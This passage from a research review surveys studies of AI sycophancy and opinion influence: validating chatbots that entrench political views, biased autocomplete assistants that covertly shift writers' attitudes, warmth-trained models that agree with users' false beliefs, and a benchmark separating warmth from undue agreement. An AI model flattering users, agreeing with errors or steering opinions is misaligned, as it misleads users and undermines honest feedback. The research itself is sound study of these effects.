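This comparison uses only each model's first reply, so it would miss an assistant that starts out balanced but gives way when the user insists. About a quarter of the replies contained no identifiable argument for either side, and the researchers scored these as evenly balanced, which may make the models look somewhat more alike than they are. The prompts were also about economic decisions. An assistant can be even-handed about a savings account and still overpraise an essay, and other tests have found excessive praise far more common in moral discussion than in chemistry.

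The participants did not want more sycophancy, either. They rated the confidence-building version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred a sycophantic chatbot, but they compared it with one that challenged people's beliefs. Both results make sense if people like an assistant that mildly supports them but get little from one that agrees with everything.

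### Do people discount the flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with their discounting model, in which people allow for the flattery they expect. In this model, sycophancy weakens the convergence only when the assistant flatters more than the user expected.

Two of their results fit this account. The version told to build confidence produced less convergence, and it was more sycophantic than anything on the market, so users would not have been prepared for it. People who used AI at least weekly, and so had more experience of how it behaves, converged more than people who used it less often (p = .02).

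Neither result requires users to discount the assistant's flattery, though. The two columnists who disagreed about the car ban ended up closer in their views even when they took its flattering figures at face value. Flattering advice can have this effect because it still contains some information. Frequent users may also be better at asking useful questions.

Rathje and colleagues' participants considered the validating chatbot unbiased, which is more awkward evidence because people don't usually correct for a bias they haven't noticed. Perhaps some do correct for it without being able to say so, or perhaps people discount advice about savings more readily than support for their politics.

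There is better evidence for the simpler part of the explanation, that the assistant supplied useful information. People's views converged more when the assistant stated more facts, and less when it agreed with or flattered them more. The length of the chat made no difference, so extra time to think probably wasn't the cause. These are correlations, however, and people who were already ready to reconsider may have prompted different replies from the assistant.

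### Many conversations instead of one

Most of this evidence comes from conversations that lasted a few minutes, while a writer may consult an assistant every day for a year. Any effects could fade between conversations or build up with repeated use.

Kim and colleagues found that their chatbots changed how people felt about the parties but not people's own positions. For instance, participants felt warmer towards the opposing party after talking to a chatbot that played one of its members and agreed with them. When the researchers surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later, nearly all the differences between the groups had gone. The exception was that people whose chatbot had played a member of their own party and disagreed with them still saw themselves as further from that party.

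Repeated contact can have the opposite result, as Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers exaggerated this small bias and answered "sad" 65% of the time. When human answers are inconsistent, a program can predict them better by relying on whatever bias they share.

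A new group then judged 300 sets. After each judgement, they saw the program's answer and could change their own. Before seeing any of the program's answers, this group had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. Once the exchange began, their first answer to each set, given before they saw the program's, was "sad" 56.3% of the time overall and 61.4% in the last block. People in another group, who saw answers from other humans, did not become more biased.

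This experiment shows a program steering people's judgements, although people have cited it in warnings about sycophancy. The program gave the same answers whoever was looking at the faces, and the participants had no overall bias for it to reinforce. The experiment is relevant here because the program's influence grew with repetition and carried over into judgements people made before seeing its answer. It doesn't show whether the same would happen with an assistant that follows the user's own opinion, and looking at faces for half a second differs greatly from thinking about an argument.

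### Which differences explain the conflict?

The main experiments are easier to reconcile once default assistants are separated from those with instructions to agree.

| Study | Assistant | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Default | Chat about pets | None on attitudes |
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | Chat about pets | More extreme and more certain |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Imitates a consumer assistant | No chat | Groups 0.22 SD closer |
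| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to build confidence | No chat | No clear change |
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirms as often as leading assistants | Disapproving chatbot | 1.03 points more "in the right" |
| Ryu and colleagues | Told to praise the choice | Balanced chatbot | Confidence up 9.0 points, against 4.7 |

The evidence is mixed on whether agreement affects attitudes but not choices. Ryu and colleagues' results lend the idea some support, since confidence rose while decisions stayed the same. A choice between two options can hide large shifts, but most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks used finer scales, and on those the groups moved closer together. Their assistant also brought people together about equally in moral and non-moral tasks. Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes throughout but found entrenchment with one kind of chatbot and not with another.

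The assistant's instructions are the best-supported explanation because two teams varied them while keeping the rest of the experiment the same. In both cases, telling the assistant to be more agreeable moved the results towards entrenchment. Users of the default model in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle became slightly more confident, which is a partial exception, but that experiment had no group working without a chatbot for comparison.

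In the quarrel study, the disapproving chatbot used for comparison may have produced some or all of the difference, which explains much of what is puzzling about the study. This can't explain the results of the political experiments, because they included a group that talked about pets, and people still became more extreme after talking to a validating chatbot.

Two teams told their assistants to be more agreeable, with different results. One assistant entrenched political views, while the other only stopped bringing people together. The facts the assistants offered may explain the difference. Facts made people more extreme in one experiment and brought them together in the other, so their effect seems to depend on whether they all pointed the same way. Rathje and colleagues attribute the entrenchment they found to one-sided facts, whereas in the other experiment even the assistant told to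 build confidence gave 23% of its arguments to the other side.

Conlon and Schwardmann's figures allow a rough guess at the point where an assistant stops bringing people's views together and starts pushing them apart. When the share of supporting arguments rose from 62% to 77%, the convergence shrank from 0.22 to 0.03. If that trend continued in a straight line, the threshold would be about 80%. This estimate rests on only two data points, and the threshold might be lower in politics, where people care more about being right than they do in a savings task. But such a threshold would explain why both teams got the results they did. Flattery was the weakest predictor of how far people converged, which agrees with Rathje and colleagues' finding about validation.

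### The closest case to a draft

None of these people was getting feedback on a draft. The conversations in Rathje and colleagues' experiments come closest, because a columnist seeking feedback also starts with a position on a public question and hears reasons for or against it. Those experiments suggest that a default assistant would leave the columnist's opinion roughly unchanged, while one instructed to be supportive would strengthen it.

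Other experiments partly resemble a writer's situation. Kim and colleagues' participants wrote down a position and got a reply to their own words, though they wrote very little and did not ask whether it was any good. The people in the quarrel study had a personal stake, as many writers do. Sharma, Liao and Xiao's participants wrote an essay, but only after they had finished using the chatbot.

The main difference is what writers ask for. Participants in the decision experiment told the assistant which way they were leaning and left it free to raise arguments on either side. A columnist is more likely to paste in a finished case for closing the centre to cars and ask how to make it more convincing. Nearly everything in a useful answer will support the closure, so an assistant could easily exceed 80% without being sycophantic.

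## Can writing with an assistant change what the writer thinks?

An assistant that completes people's sentences as they type can change their opinions as well as their text. In experiments, the shift is modest and most writers do not notice it. This is a form of steering, because the suggestions favour the same side whoever is typing. An assistant biased towards car-free city centres would suggest the same reasons to a columnist who supports the policy and to one who opposes it. By contrast, the validating chatbots that made people surer of their politics gave each person support for their own side.

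### Five sentences about social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an inline GPT-3 assistant that the researchers had set to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever a participant stopped typing for three-quarters of a second, a suggestion soon appeared in grey after their last word. Participants could accept it word by word with the tab key.

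To keep the assistant on one side, the researchers first put a hidden instruction before each participant's text. But when someone argued strongly for the opposite view, the suggestions often followed that person's opinion instead. To prevent this, the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the latest sentence.

Five hundred judges labelled participants' sentences. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Those whose assistant favoured either view were about twice as likely to argue for that view.

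Convenience explains part of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But the effect was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes, and participants on average typed 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions in the other direction, and each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Making existing supporters firmer would not have raised the proportion of supporters, so the favourable assistant must have won over some people who would otherwise have been undecided or opposed.

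Jakesch and colleagues tested only one topic, which they chose because few people hold entrenched views on it. They also did not ask for opinions before the writing task, in case stating one made people stick to it.

### Exams, executions and fracking

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, with Jakesch and others, addressed both limitations in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. They published the work in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

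In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without its help. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose.

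In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

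People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. In the second experiment, their views had shifted from their own earlier answers, while the views of people who wrote alone had not. This is better evidence than a comparison of groups only after writing, though the average shift doesn't show whether people who opposed the assistant's position moved as far as those who already agreed with it.

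About 30% of the assisted writers in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to accept nothing, they may already have differed from the other writers. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them. If that was true here, the group contained more opponents of testing than average, which would have made any shift in favour of testing look smaller.

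Roughly three-quarters of participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the earlier study, only 30% of people who disagreed with the assistant's slant noticed it, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it.

Mor Naaman, another member of the team, told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the outcome of an election. The experiments are far from showing that an assistant could do this. The researchers measured opinions soon after a single essay, so they do not know whether the shift lasts for weeks. They also set the assistant to favour one side more consistently than an ordinary product would. But people use ordinary products every day, and repeated use might increase the effect.

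### When the suggestion comes before the idea

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while people write. They gave 19 people the social media question and an assistant with a slant, then replayed each session and asked the participants what they had been thinking when each suggestion appeared.

The participants began by searching their memories. One thought of friends made during the pandemic, and another thought of a wife who had lost friends over politics. But the assistant offered its text after they had paused for a second or two, which is when a writer is working out what to say. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

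From then on, participants mostly asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is easier than working out what they thought. They accepted sentences they would not have written, as long as they didn't object to them. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted points about fake news and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong". By that standard, a writer can accept a series of true statements and end up with a one-sided essay.

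Participants then made the assistant's text their own by shortening it, changing "however" to "but" or adding an example from their own lives, but they usually kept the idea. Even when they disagreed with the assistant, its suggestions could determine what they wrote about. One participant who disliked its cheerful suggestions wrote replies to them instead of the points that participant might otherwise have made.

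Bhat and colleagues also took a closer look at 1,291 of the writing sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded, so their analysis is not an independent replication of the earlier experiment. People with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. Based on the pauses of people who wrote alone, suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds if the assisted writers had ignored them. The assisted writers probably spent the other 40 seconds or so reading and judging them.

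Seeing at least one suggestion about a topic, such as loneliness, multiplied the odds of writing about it by 3.97. In the text people typed themselves, the odds rose by a factor of 1.65. If a topic would otherwise appear in 20% of essays, these factors would raise that to about 50% and 29%, respectively.

Those figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what the person had already typed. Someone who began by writing about loneliness would have seen suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable assistant devoted more to global connections.

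### Why the opinion follows the text

The simplest explanation is that writers borrow the assistant's arguments and find them convincing. One of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant. Changing one's mind because of a good new argument is reasonable, though less so when the assistant supplies arguments for only one side.

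Borrowed arguments do not seem to fully explain the shift in opinion. In the experiment on standardised testing, the inline suggestions shifted opinions more than the list of arguments did. In the preprint, Williams-Ceci and colleagues concluded that part of the influence came from people including the biased views in their own writing. In the abstract of the journal version, which beSpacific reproduces, they claim only that the suggestions did not work entirely by making biased information easier to bring to mind.

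The caution is justified, because the two groups differed in more than what they wrote. People could skim the list before they began, whereas the assistant offered an argument when it fitted their sentence, and another after the next pause. They may simply have paid more attention to the assistant than to the list.

A second explanation is self-persuasion, the tendency of people to come to believe what they have said or written, also known as "saying is believing". Williams-Ceci described three versions of it to Dolan:

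- Cognitive dissonance: people notice a mismatch between their opinion and their essay, and adjust the opinion to fit.
- Self-perception: people infer what they think from what they have written, much as an outsider would.
- Biased scanning: writing for one side brings its arguments to mind, and those arguments are still there when the survey asks for an opinion.

The experiments were not designed to decide between these explanations. The first two require someone to have written something that supports the assistant's position, so they do not easily explain the results for people who accepted no suggestions. But these people may have written such text in their own words, since Bhat and colleagues found that suggested topics also appeared in text people typed themselves. Self-perception should matter most for people without a firm opinion. If it is the main cause, essays about the death penalty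 should shift opinions less than essays about a topic that most people have rarely considered.

The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment suggesting that writing with an assistant can also affect decisions. Participants wrote evaluations of job candidates with an AI assistant and then decided what to pay them. They offered a candidate called Jennifer significantly less than one called John when the suggestions were neutral or stressed warmth. When the suggestions described Jennifer as analytical and confident, most of the gap disappeared. The researchers attribute this to the words the evaluators used. However, evaluators who trusted the assistant might have raised their offers just from reading that Jennifer was analytical.

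The assistant may also influence opinions by distracting writers from their own ideas. A columnist about to remember a neighbour's trouble with deliveries may instead read a suggested sentence about cleaner air and never return to the neighbour. This can happen together with self-persuasion, because the distraction affects which arguments the columnist goes on to write and believe. The interviews and the time that suggestions spent on screen support this explanation, although neither shows that the most distracted people also changed their minds most. Naaman asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, which should weaken the effect if distraction is an important cause.

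### Why the warnings failed

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in participants' views. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

The interviews suggest a reason. Bhat and colleagues' participants felt in control because they could reject or delete any suggestion, so a warning would only have advised what they believed they were already doing. They were checking whether they agreed with each sentence, which can catch a false statement but not a biased selection of true ones. Nor can it restore an idea that the suggestion interrupted.

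A warning is also hard to act on. A writer who knows that an assistant inflates its ratings by one point can subtract a point, but there is no obvious way to adjust for an argument about the Eighth Amendment. Warning people after they have written the essay is probably too late if the writing itself changed their minds. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning may have to appear beside the suggestion.

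In another large study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), warnings had no reliable effect on what writers accepted. The researchers told some of 669 British writers that AI tends, for example, to make political opinions seem more extreme. These writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing an AI-written paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. They edited the AI paragraph no more often than writers who saw no warning, and were about as likely to prefer it.

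### Do writers become more alike or further apart?

An assistant that echoes each writer's own views should keep writers apart or drive them further apart, while suggestions from an assistant they all share should make them more alike. Researchers have found signs of both effects, partly because they measured different things.

The evidence of convergence is strongest for style and ideas. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which argumentative essays written with a feedback-tuned model resembled one another more in both wording and content. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reports Doshi and Hauser's finding that AI-generated ideas made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues,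 who found that AI made style more uniform but left the core content unchanged, so people can start to sound alike while still disagreeing.

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people wrote essays alone, with one general assistant, or with two assistants in specialised roles. Both kinds of help improved the essays, but the two specialised assistants preserved more variety of ideas across writers than the single assistant did.

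Essays written with an assistant can also converge in the position they take. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the 55 had it generate much of their text. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote without the model, and the heavy users' essays clustered tightly when mapped by meaning. Essays by people who used the model only lightly, for instance to look things up or get advice, resembled those written without it.

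Participants chose how much to use the model, so light use may not be what protected those who used it little. Those with a clear opinion may have had less reason to ask for a draft, and those without one may have been happy to accept a neutral essay. The same paper has better evidence about editing, from 86 student essays on self-driving cars written in 2021. Three models revised the essays and all moved them in a similar direction, while the students' own revisions moved them less and in varied directions. Even a request to correct grammar could alter an argument. One student wrote that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

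Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more opinionated. In their main study, 1,501 people in Britain gave their views on political proposals, and a model wrote a paragraph for each view, which the participants could edit. Readers who did not know about the AI rated the opinions in these paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, than those in paragraphs the same people had written alone. Yet the AI-assisted paragraphs seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers judged.

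AI raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers who had seemed unsure in their own paragraphs, but by only 2.6 points for those who had already seemed confident. So writers on opposite sides could appear further apart in their politics while seeming more alike in their confidence. These are readers' impressions, and the study did not measure whether the writers' own opinions changed.

The contrast with Abdulhai and colleagues probably depends on whether the model received the writer's position. In the British study, every model did, as a rating, a list of reasons or a full paragraph. A person who asks for an essay on money and happiness may give no position, and the model then uses its own default, which is much the same for everyone who asks.

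Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out a similar contrast mathematically for writing style. In their model, writers repeatedly adapt to an assistant that is itself learning from what writers produce. When all writers conform to the same degree, their equations imply that

lasting gap between two writers = gap between their preferred styles × (1 − λ) / (1 − λρ)

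Here λ is how far the writers conform to the assistant, from 0 to 1, and ρ is how far each writer's assistant learns from that writer alone rather than from everybody. Suppose one writer would naturally use long sentences 10% of the time and another 50%, and λ is 0.5. If they share an assistant (ρ = 0), the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. If their assistants are half personalised (ρ = 0.5), it settles at about 27. If their assistants are fully personalised (ρ = 1), it stays at 40, because each assistant reproduces its writer's own style. The gap never exceeds 40, since nothing in the model exaggerates a writer's style as a flattering assistant might exaggerate an opinion.

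Opinions may not behave like sentence length, but for both it seems to matter whether the assistant's text depends on the writer's view. Before Jakesch and colleagues added their second hidden instruction, their assistant's suggestions followed participants' views when they argued strongly against the side it was set to favour. When a columnist hasn't written anything yet, an ordinary assistant has no opinion to follow, so its suggestions will reflect its defaults and resemble what other columnists see. Once the columnist has written three paragraphs in favour of closing the centre, the next suggestion will probably favour closing it too, though the reasons and phrasing may still be the ones the assistant offers every other supporter.

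## Does a human-like manner make agreement more persuasive?

Inline suggestions can change people's opinions even though they hardly sound like a person. Chat assistants often do sound like one, and a common worry is that this makes their agreement more persuasive. Freire and colleagues warn that people treat fluent chatbots as they would "a friend or a trusted expert". The worry depends on three claims: that a warm manner makes an assistant seem more human, that people trust it more as a result, and that this trust makes its agreement more persuasive. Researchers have good evidence for the first claim, mixed evidence for the second and very little for the third.

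### What makes people trust a chatbot

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, whose average age was 21, talk to a chatbot running Gemini 2.0. For about half of them, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. For the others, they varied its cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Each quality had three levels, and participants rated every combination in their half of the study on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the average ratings rose from the lowest level to the highest.

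| Quality | Rise in human-likeness | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | No clear effect | 2.31 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | No clear effect |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Competence increased people's trust in the chatbot the most, without making it seem any more human. Warmth had the largest effect on how human it seemed. Nearly all the benefit of warmth came from moving from the lowest level to the middle one, so making an assistant warmer than that would gain little. There was no sign that warmth increased the effect of competence.

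Participants encountered nine versions in a row, which probably made the differences more obvious than they would be in ordinary use. Kadambi and colleagues measured trust but did not test whether anyone changed their mind.

### The same verdict in two styles

Cheng and colleagues tested this in two experiments before they studied live chats about real quarrels. In study 2a, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit posts. In each case, the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or condemned their actions, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

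Endorsement raised participants' sense of being right by 2.07 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.75 to 2.39) and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.34. Style had no significant effect on either rating and did not significantly change the effect of endorsement.

The experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about half a point, judging by the width of the published intervals. Even half a point would be only a quarter of the effect of the endorsement itself.

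Style interacted with endorsement on one measure, moral trust (belief in the adviser's integrity). The interaction was −0.57, and its confidence interval only just excluded zero. On the usual reading of such an analysis, endorsement raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the reply was machine-like, but by only about 0.04 when it was warm. If warmth made agreement more credible, endorsement should have raised trust more when the reply was warm. But this was one barely significant result among several outcomes, so it would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

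### When people believe a person is replying

In study 2b, Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people the neutral, AI-written replies from study 2a, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People who thought the adviser was human rated its integrity 1.09 points higher and the quality of its reply 0.64 points higher, and they were more willing to ask it for advice again.

Yet endorsement swayed both groups about equally. Overall, it raised participants' sense of being right by 1.55 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.04, and the supposed source made no significant difference to either. People can evidently think less of an adviser and still be influenced by its judgment. A writer who dismisses praise because "it's only a chatbot" may mean it and still feel more confident about the chapter.

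A larger experiment on political arguments had a similar result. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the argument to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that chance could easily explain (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger).

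When the researchers excluded people who had not believed the label, the gap grew to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance (p = .063). Older participants also responded less to the AI label than to the human one. Human authors may therefore have a small advantage. The arguments concerned policies on which few people had firm opinions, and they were not written to agree with the reader, so this experiment measured the effect of a message's source rather than of flattery.

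Other research does find an advantage for humans. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human. But Gallegos and colleagues cite another study of conversations in which the source made no significant difference, so it is unclear whether the source matters more in a conversation than in a single message.

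*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. The meta-analysis found that human and AI persuaders were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions.

Some of the disagreement in this field arises because researchers measure different things. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier work, includes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI. Study 2b shows that such ratings can fall while the arguments' effect on readers stays the same.

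### The machine as an impartial judge

A writer can misjudge the assistant by seeing it as a person, or make the opposite mistake and see it as a neutral tool that has no feelings about the draft and so no reason to flatter.

Cheng and colleagues found signs of this in study 2b, where endorsement had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. The interaction was 0.72 for their sense of being right and −0.52 for their willingness to make amends. Across the experiments, participants often described sycophantic models that had merely echoed their views as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Rathje and colleagues' participants described validating chatbots in much the same way.

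The researchers did not assign anyone to see the adviser as objective, so participants could have rated it as objective because it had told them they were right and they believed it.

Still, the idea would help explain why knowing that a reply comes from an AI offers so little protection. When a friend praises a chapter, we discount the praise because of the friendship. A chatbot seems to have no such motive to flatter, though preference training may have rewarded praise. An AI label could then make a reader trust the adviser's character less but its neutrality more, and the two effects might roughly cancel out. A writer may also combine two mistakes, feeling understood as if by a friend and believing that the feedback is as impartial as a spell-checker's.

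### Agreement with and without compliments

If people are wary of flattery, plain agreement may be more convincing than effusive agreement. Sun and Wang (2025) examined this in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, an experiment in which 224 Americans discussed driverless cars with chatbots running GPT-4o. Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Some then argued only for that opinion, while others kept presenting both sides. Some of each kind also praised participants with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the rest kept to a neutral, professional style.

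| Chatbot | Perceived authenticity (1 to 7) | Participants whose view stayed the same or grew firmer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, with compliments | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Agreed, neutral style | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Gave both sides, with compliments | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Gave both sides, neutral style | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Agreeing with users made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and the complimentary one seem less authentic. One participant whose neutral chatbot had agreed with them did not attribute the agreement to its programming, saying, "I think I was making good points". Another, who had received both agreement and compliments, compared the chatbot to a "yes man".

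Compliments also increased the feeling of contact with somebody, from 3.56 to 4.10, and people who felt this more strongly trusted the chatbot more. So a human-like manner may raise trust in one way and lower it in another, which could be why its overall effect in other experiments is so small.

The study offers suggestive evidence at best about opinions. On average, participants' attitudes to driverless cars did not change significantly. The percentages in the last column include people whose attitudes didn't change, and the difference between the two agreeable chatbots is two or three people. Participants also barely noticed the difference in style, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for qualities such as warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. Perhaps agreement feels like a compliment even when a chatbot expresses it neutrally.

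*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which reports four studies of how people perceive sycophantic replies, suggests that people respond differently to different kinds of flattery. Participants associated excitement, but not obsequiousness, with good qualities in a chatbot.

### When a change of manner changes the answer

In study 2a, the researchers controlled the verdict and the style separately. A company that makes its assistant friendlier can't be sure that only the style will change, because training a model to write more warmly may also change what it tells people.

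Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) showed this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with people to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and asked the models questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

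On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the paper's illustration, someone who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

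The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when the user stated no opinion, so sycophancy in the strict sense, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, accounts for only about 4 points of the 11-point increase.

To test whether any extra training would have made the models worse, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

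### A later test with a different control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three small models on them, once with warm replies and once with the original ones. The original replies did as much harm as the warm ones. On a test of common misconceptions, a Llama model's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either set. A Qwen model's fell from 82% to 73% with the original replies and to 76% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between casual, many-turn conversations and the short factual questions in the tests.

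This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't explain why cold replies to the same conversations did no such harm in the earlier study. The two controls also differ. GPT-4o had rewritten both the warm and the cold replies, whereas the original replies came from whatever version of ChatGPT people were using when they shared them, and may have been worse answers. All three models that Shi and colleagues trained were also small, and small models may forget more during training, as the smallest of Ibrahim and colleagues' models did.

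Their sycophancy test also could not show much. Before any extra training, the three models resisted the user's opinion in only about 4% to 6% of cases, so they had little room to become more agreeable.

Some of their other results suggest that warmth does have a drawback. They trained the same models on a smaller dataset that matched the tests more closely, using either uniformly warm replies or replies whose tone suited the subject. Uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, by 23, 9 and 13 points. Each model scored higher when the tone varied with the subject.

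Instructing a model to be warm provides a further check, because without retraining the model can't lose knowledge it already had. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm throughout reduced its accuracy on trivia from 73.2% to 62.0%. But the same instruction improved the Llama model's accuracy on mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the detailed prompt also encouraged it to reason step by step. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training. Warmth can make a model less accurate, but how much depends on the model, the task and how developers make it warm.

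These tests used questions with correct answers, and their results may not carry over to praise for a draft. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, a November 2026 comparison of four chatbot personas, how readily a persona abandoned a fact did not necessarily predict how favourably it judged the user's work. The personas had similar accuracy on neutral questions, but when the user kept disputing their answers, the objective persona ended with 81.9% correct and the most sycophantic one with 8.7%.

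### Telling warm words from a warm verdict

Warmth and undue agreement often occur together, but they can be separated. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *FIGS*, that scores them independently. A simulated user talks to an assistant over five exchanges, pressing for agreement or sharing something painful. One score measures whether the assistant yields without good reason or gives undeserved praise. The other measures whether it acknowledges and accurately describes the feelings and circumstances the user has shared, and leaves decisions to the user.

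Eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed the sycophancy test in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced these failures in every model but often made the replies colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its failures to respond properly to the person rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. When it was instructed to be both firm and warm, its sycophancy failures fell to 24.9% and it became no colder than before. This shows that a model can be considerate without giving in to the user, though the instruction may work less well elsewhere because the researchers tuned it to their own scoring rules.

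Their automated judge rates how serious a sycophantic reply is by finding the sentence that most favours the user and checking whether the advice would change without it. A writer can apply a similar test to a warm reply. Suppose an assistant tells the columnist, "I can see how much you care about this city. The survey covers only weekend shoppers, so it can't support your claim about trade." The advice is the same without the first sentence. If the assistant had written, "You care so much about this city that readers will forgive the thin evidence", removing the kind words would change the advice, because they are the only reason given for readers to forgive the evidence.

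## How does an assistant's feedback differ from a human reader's?

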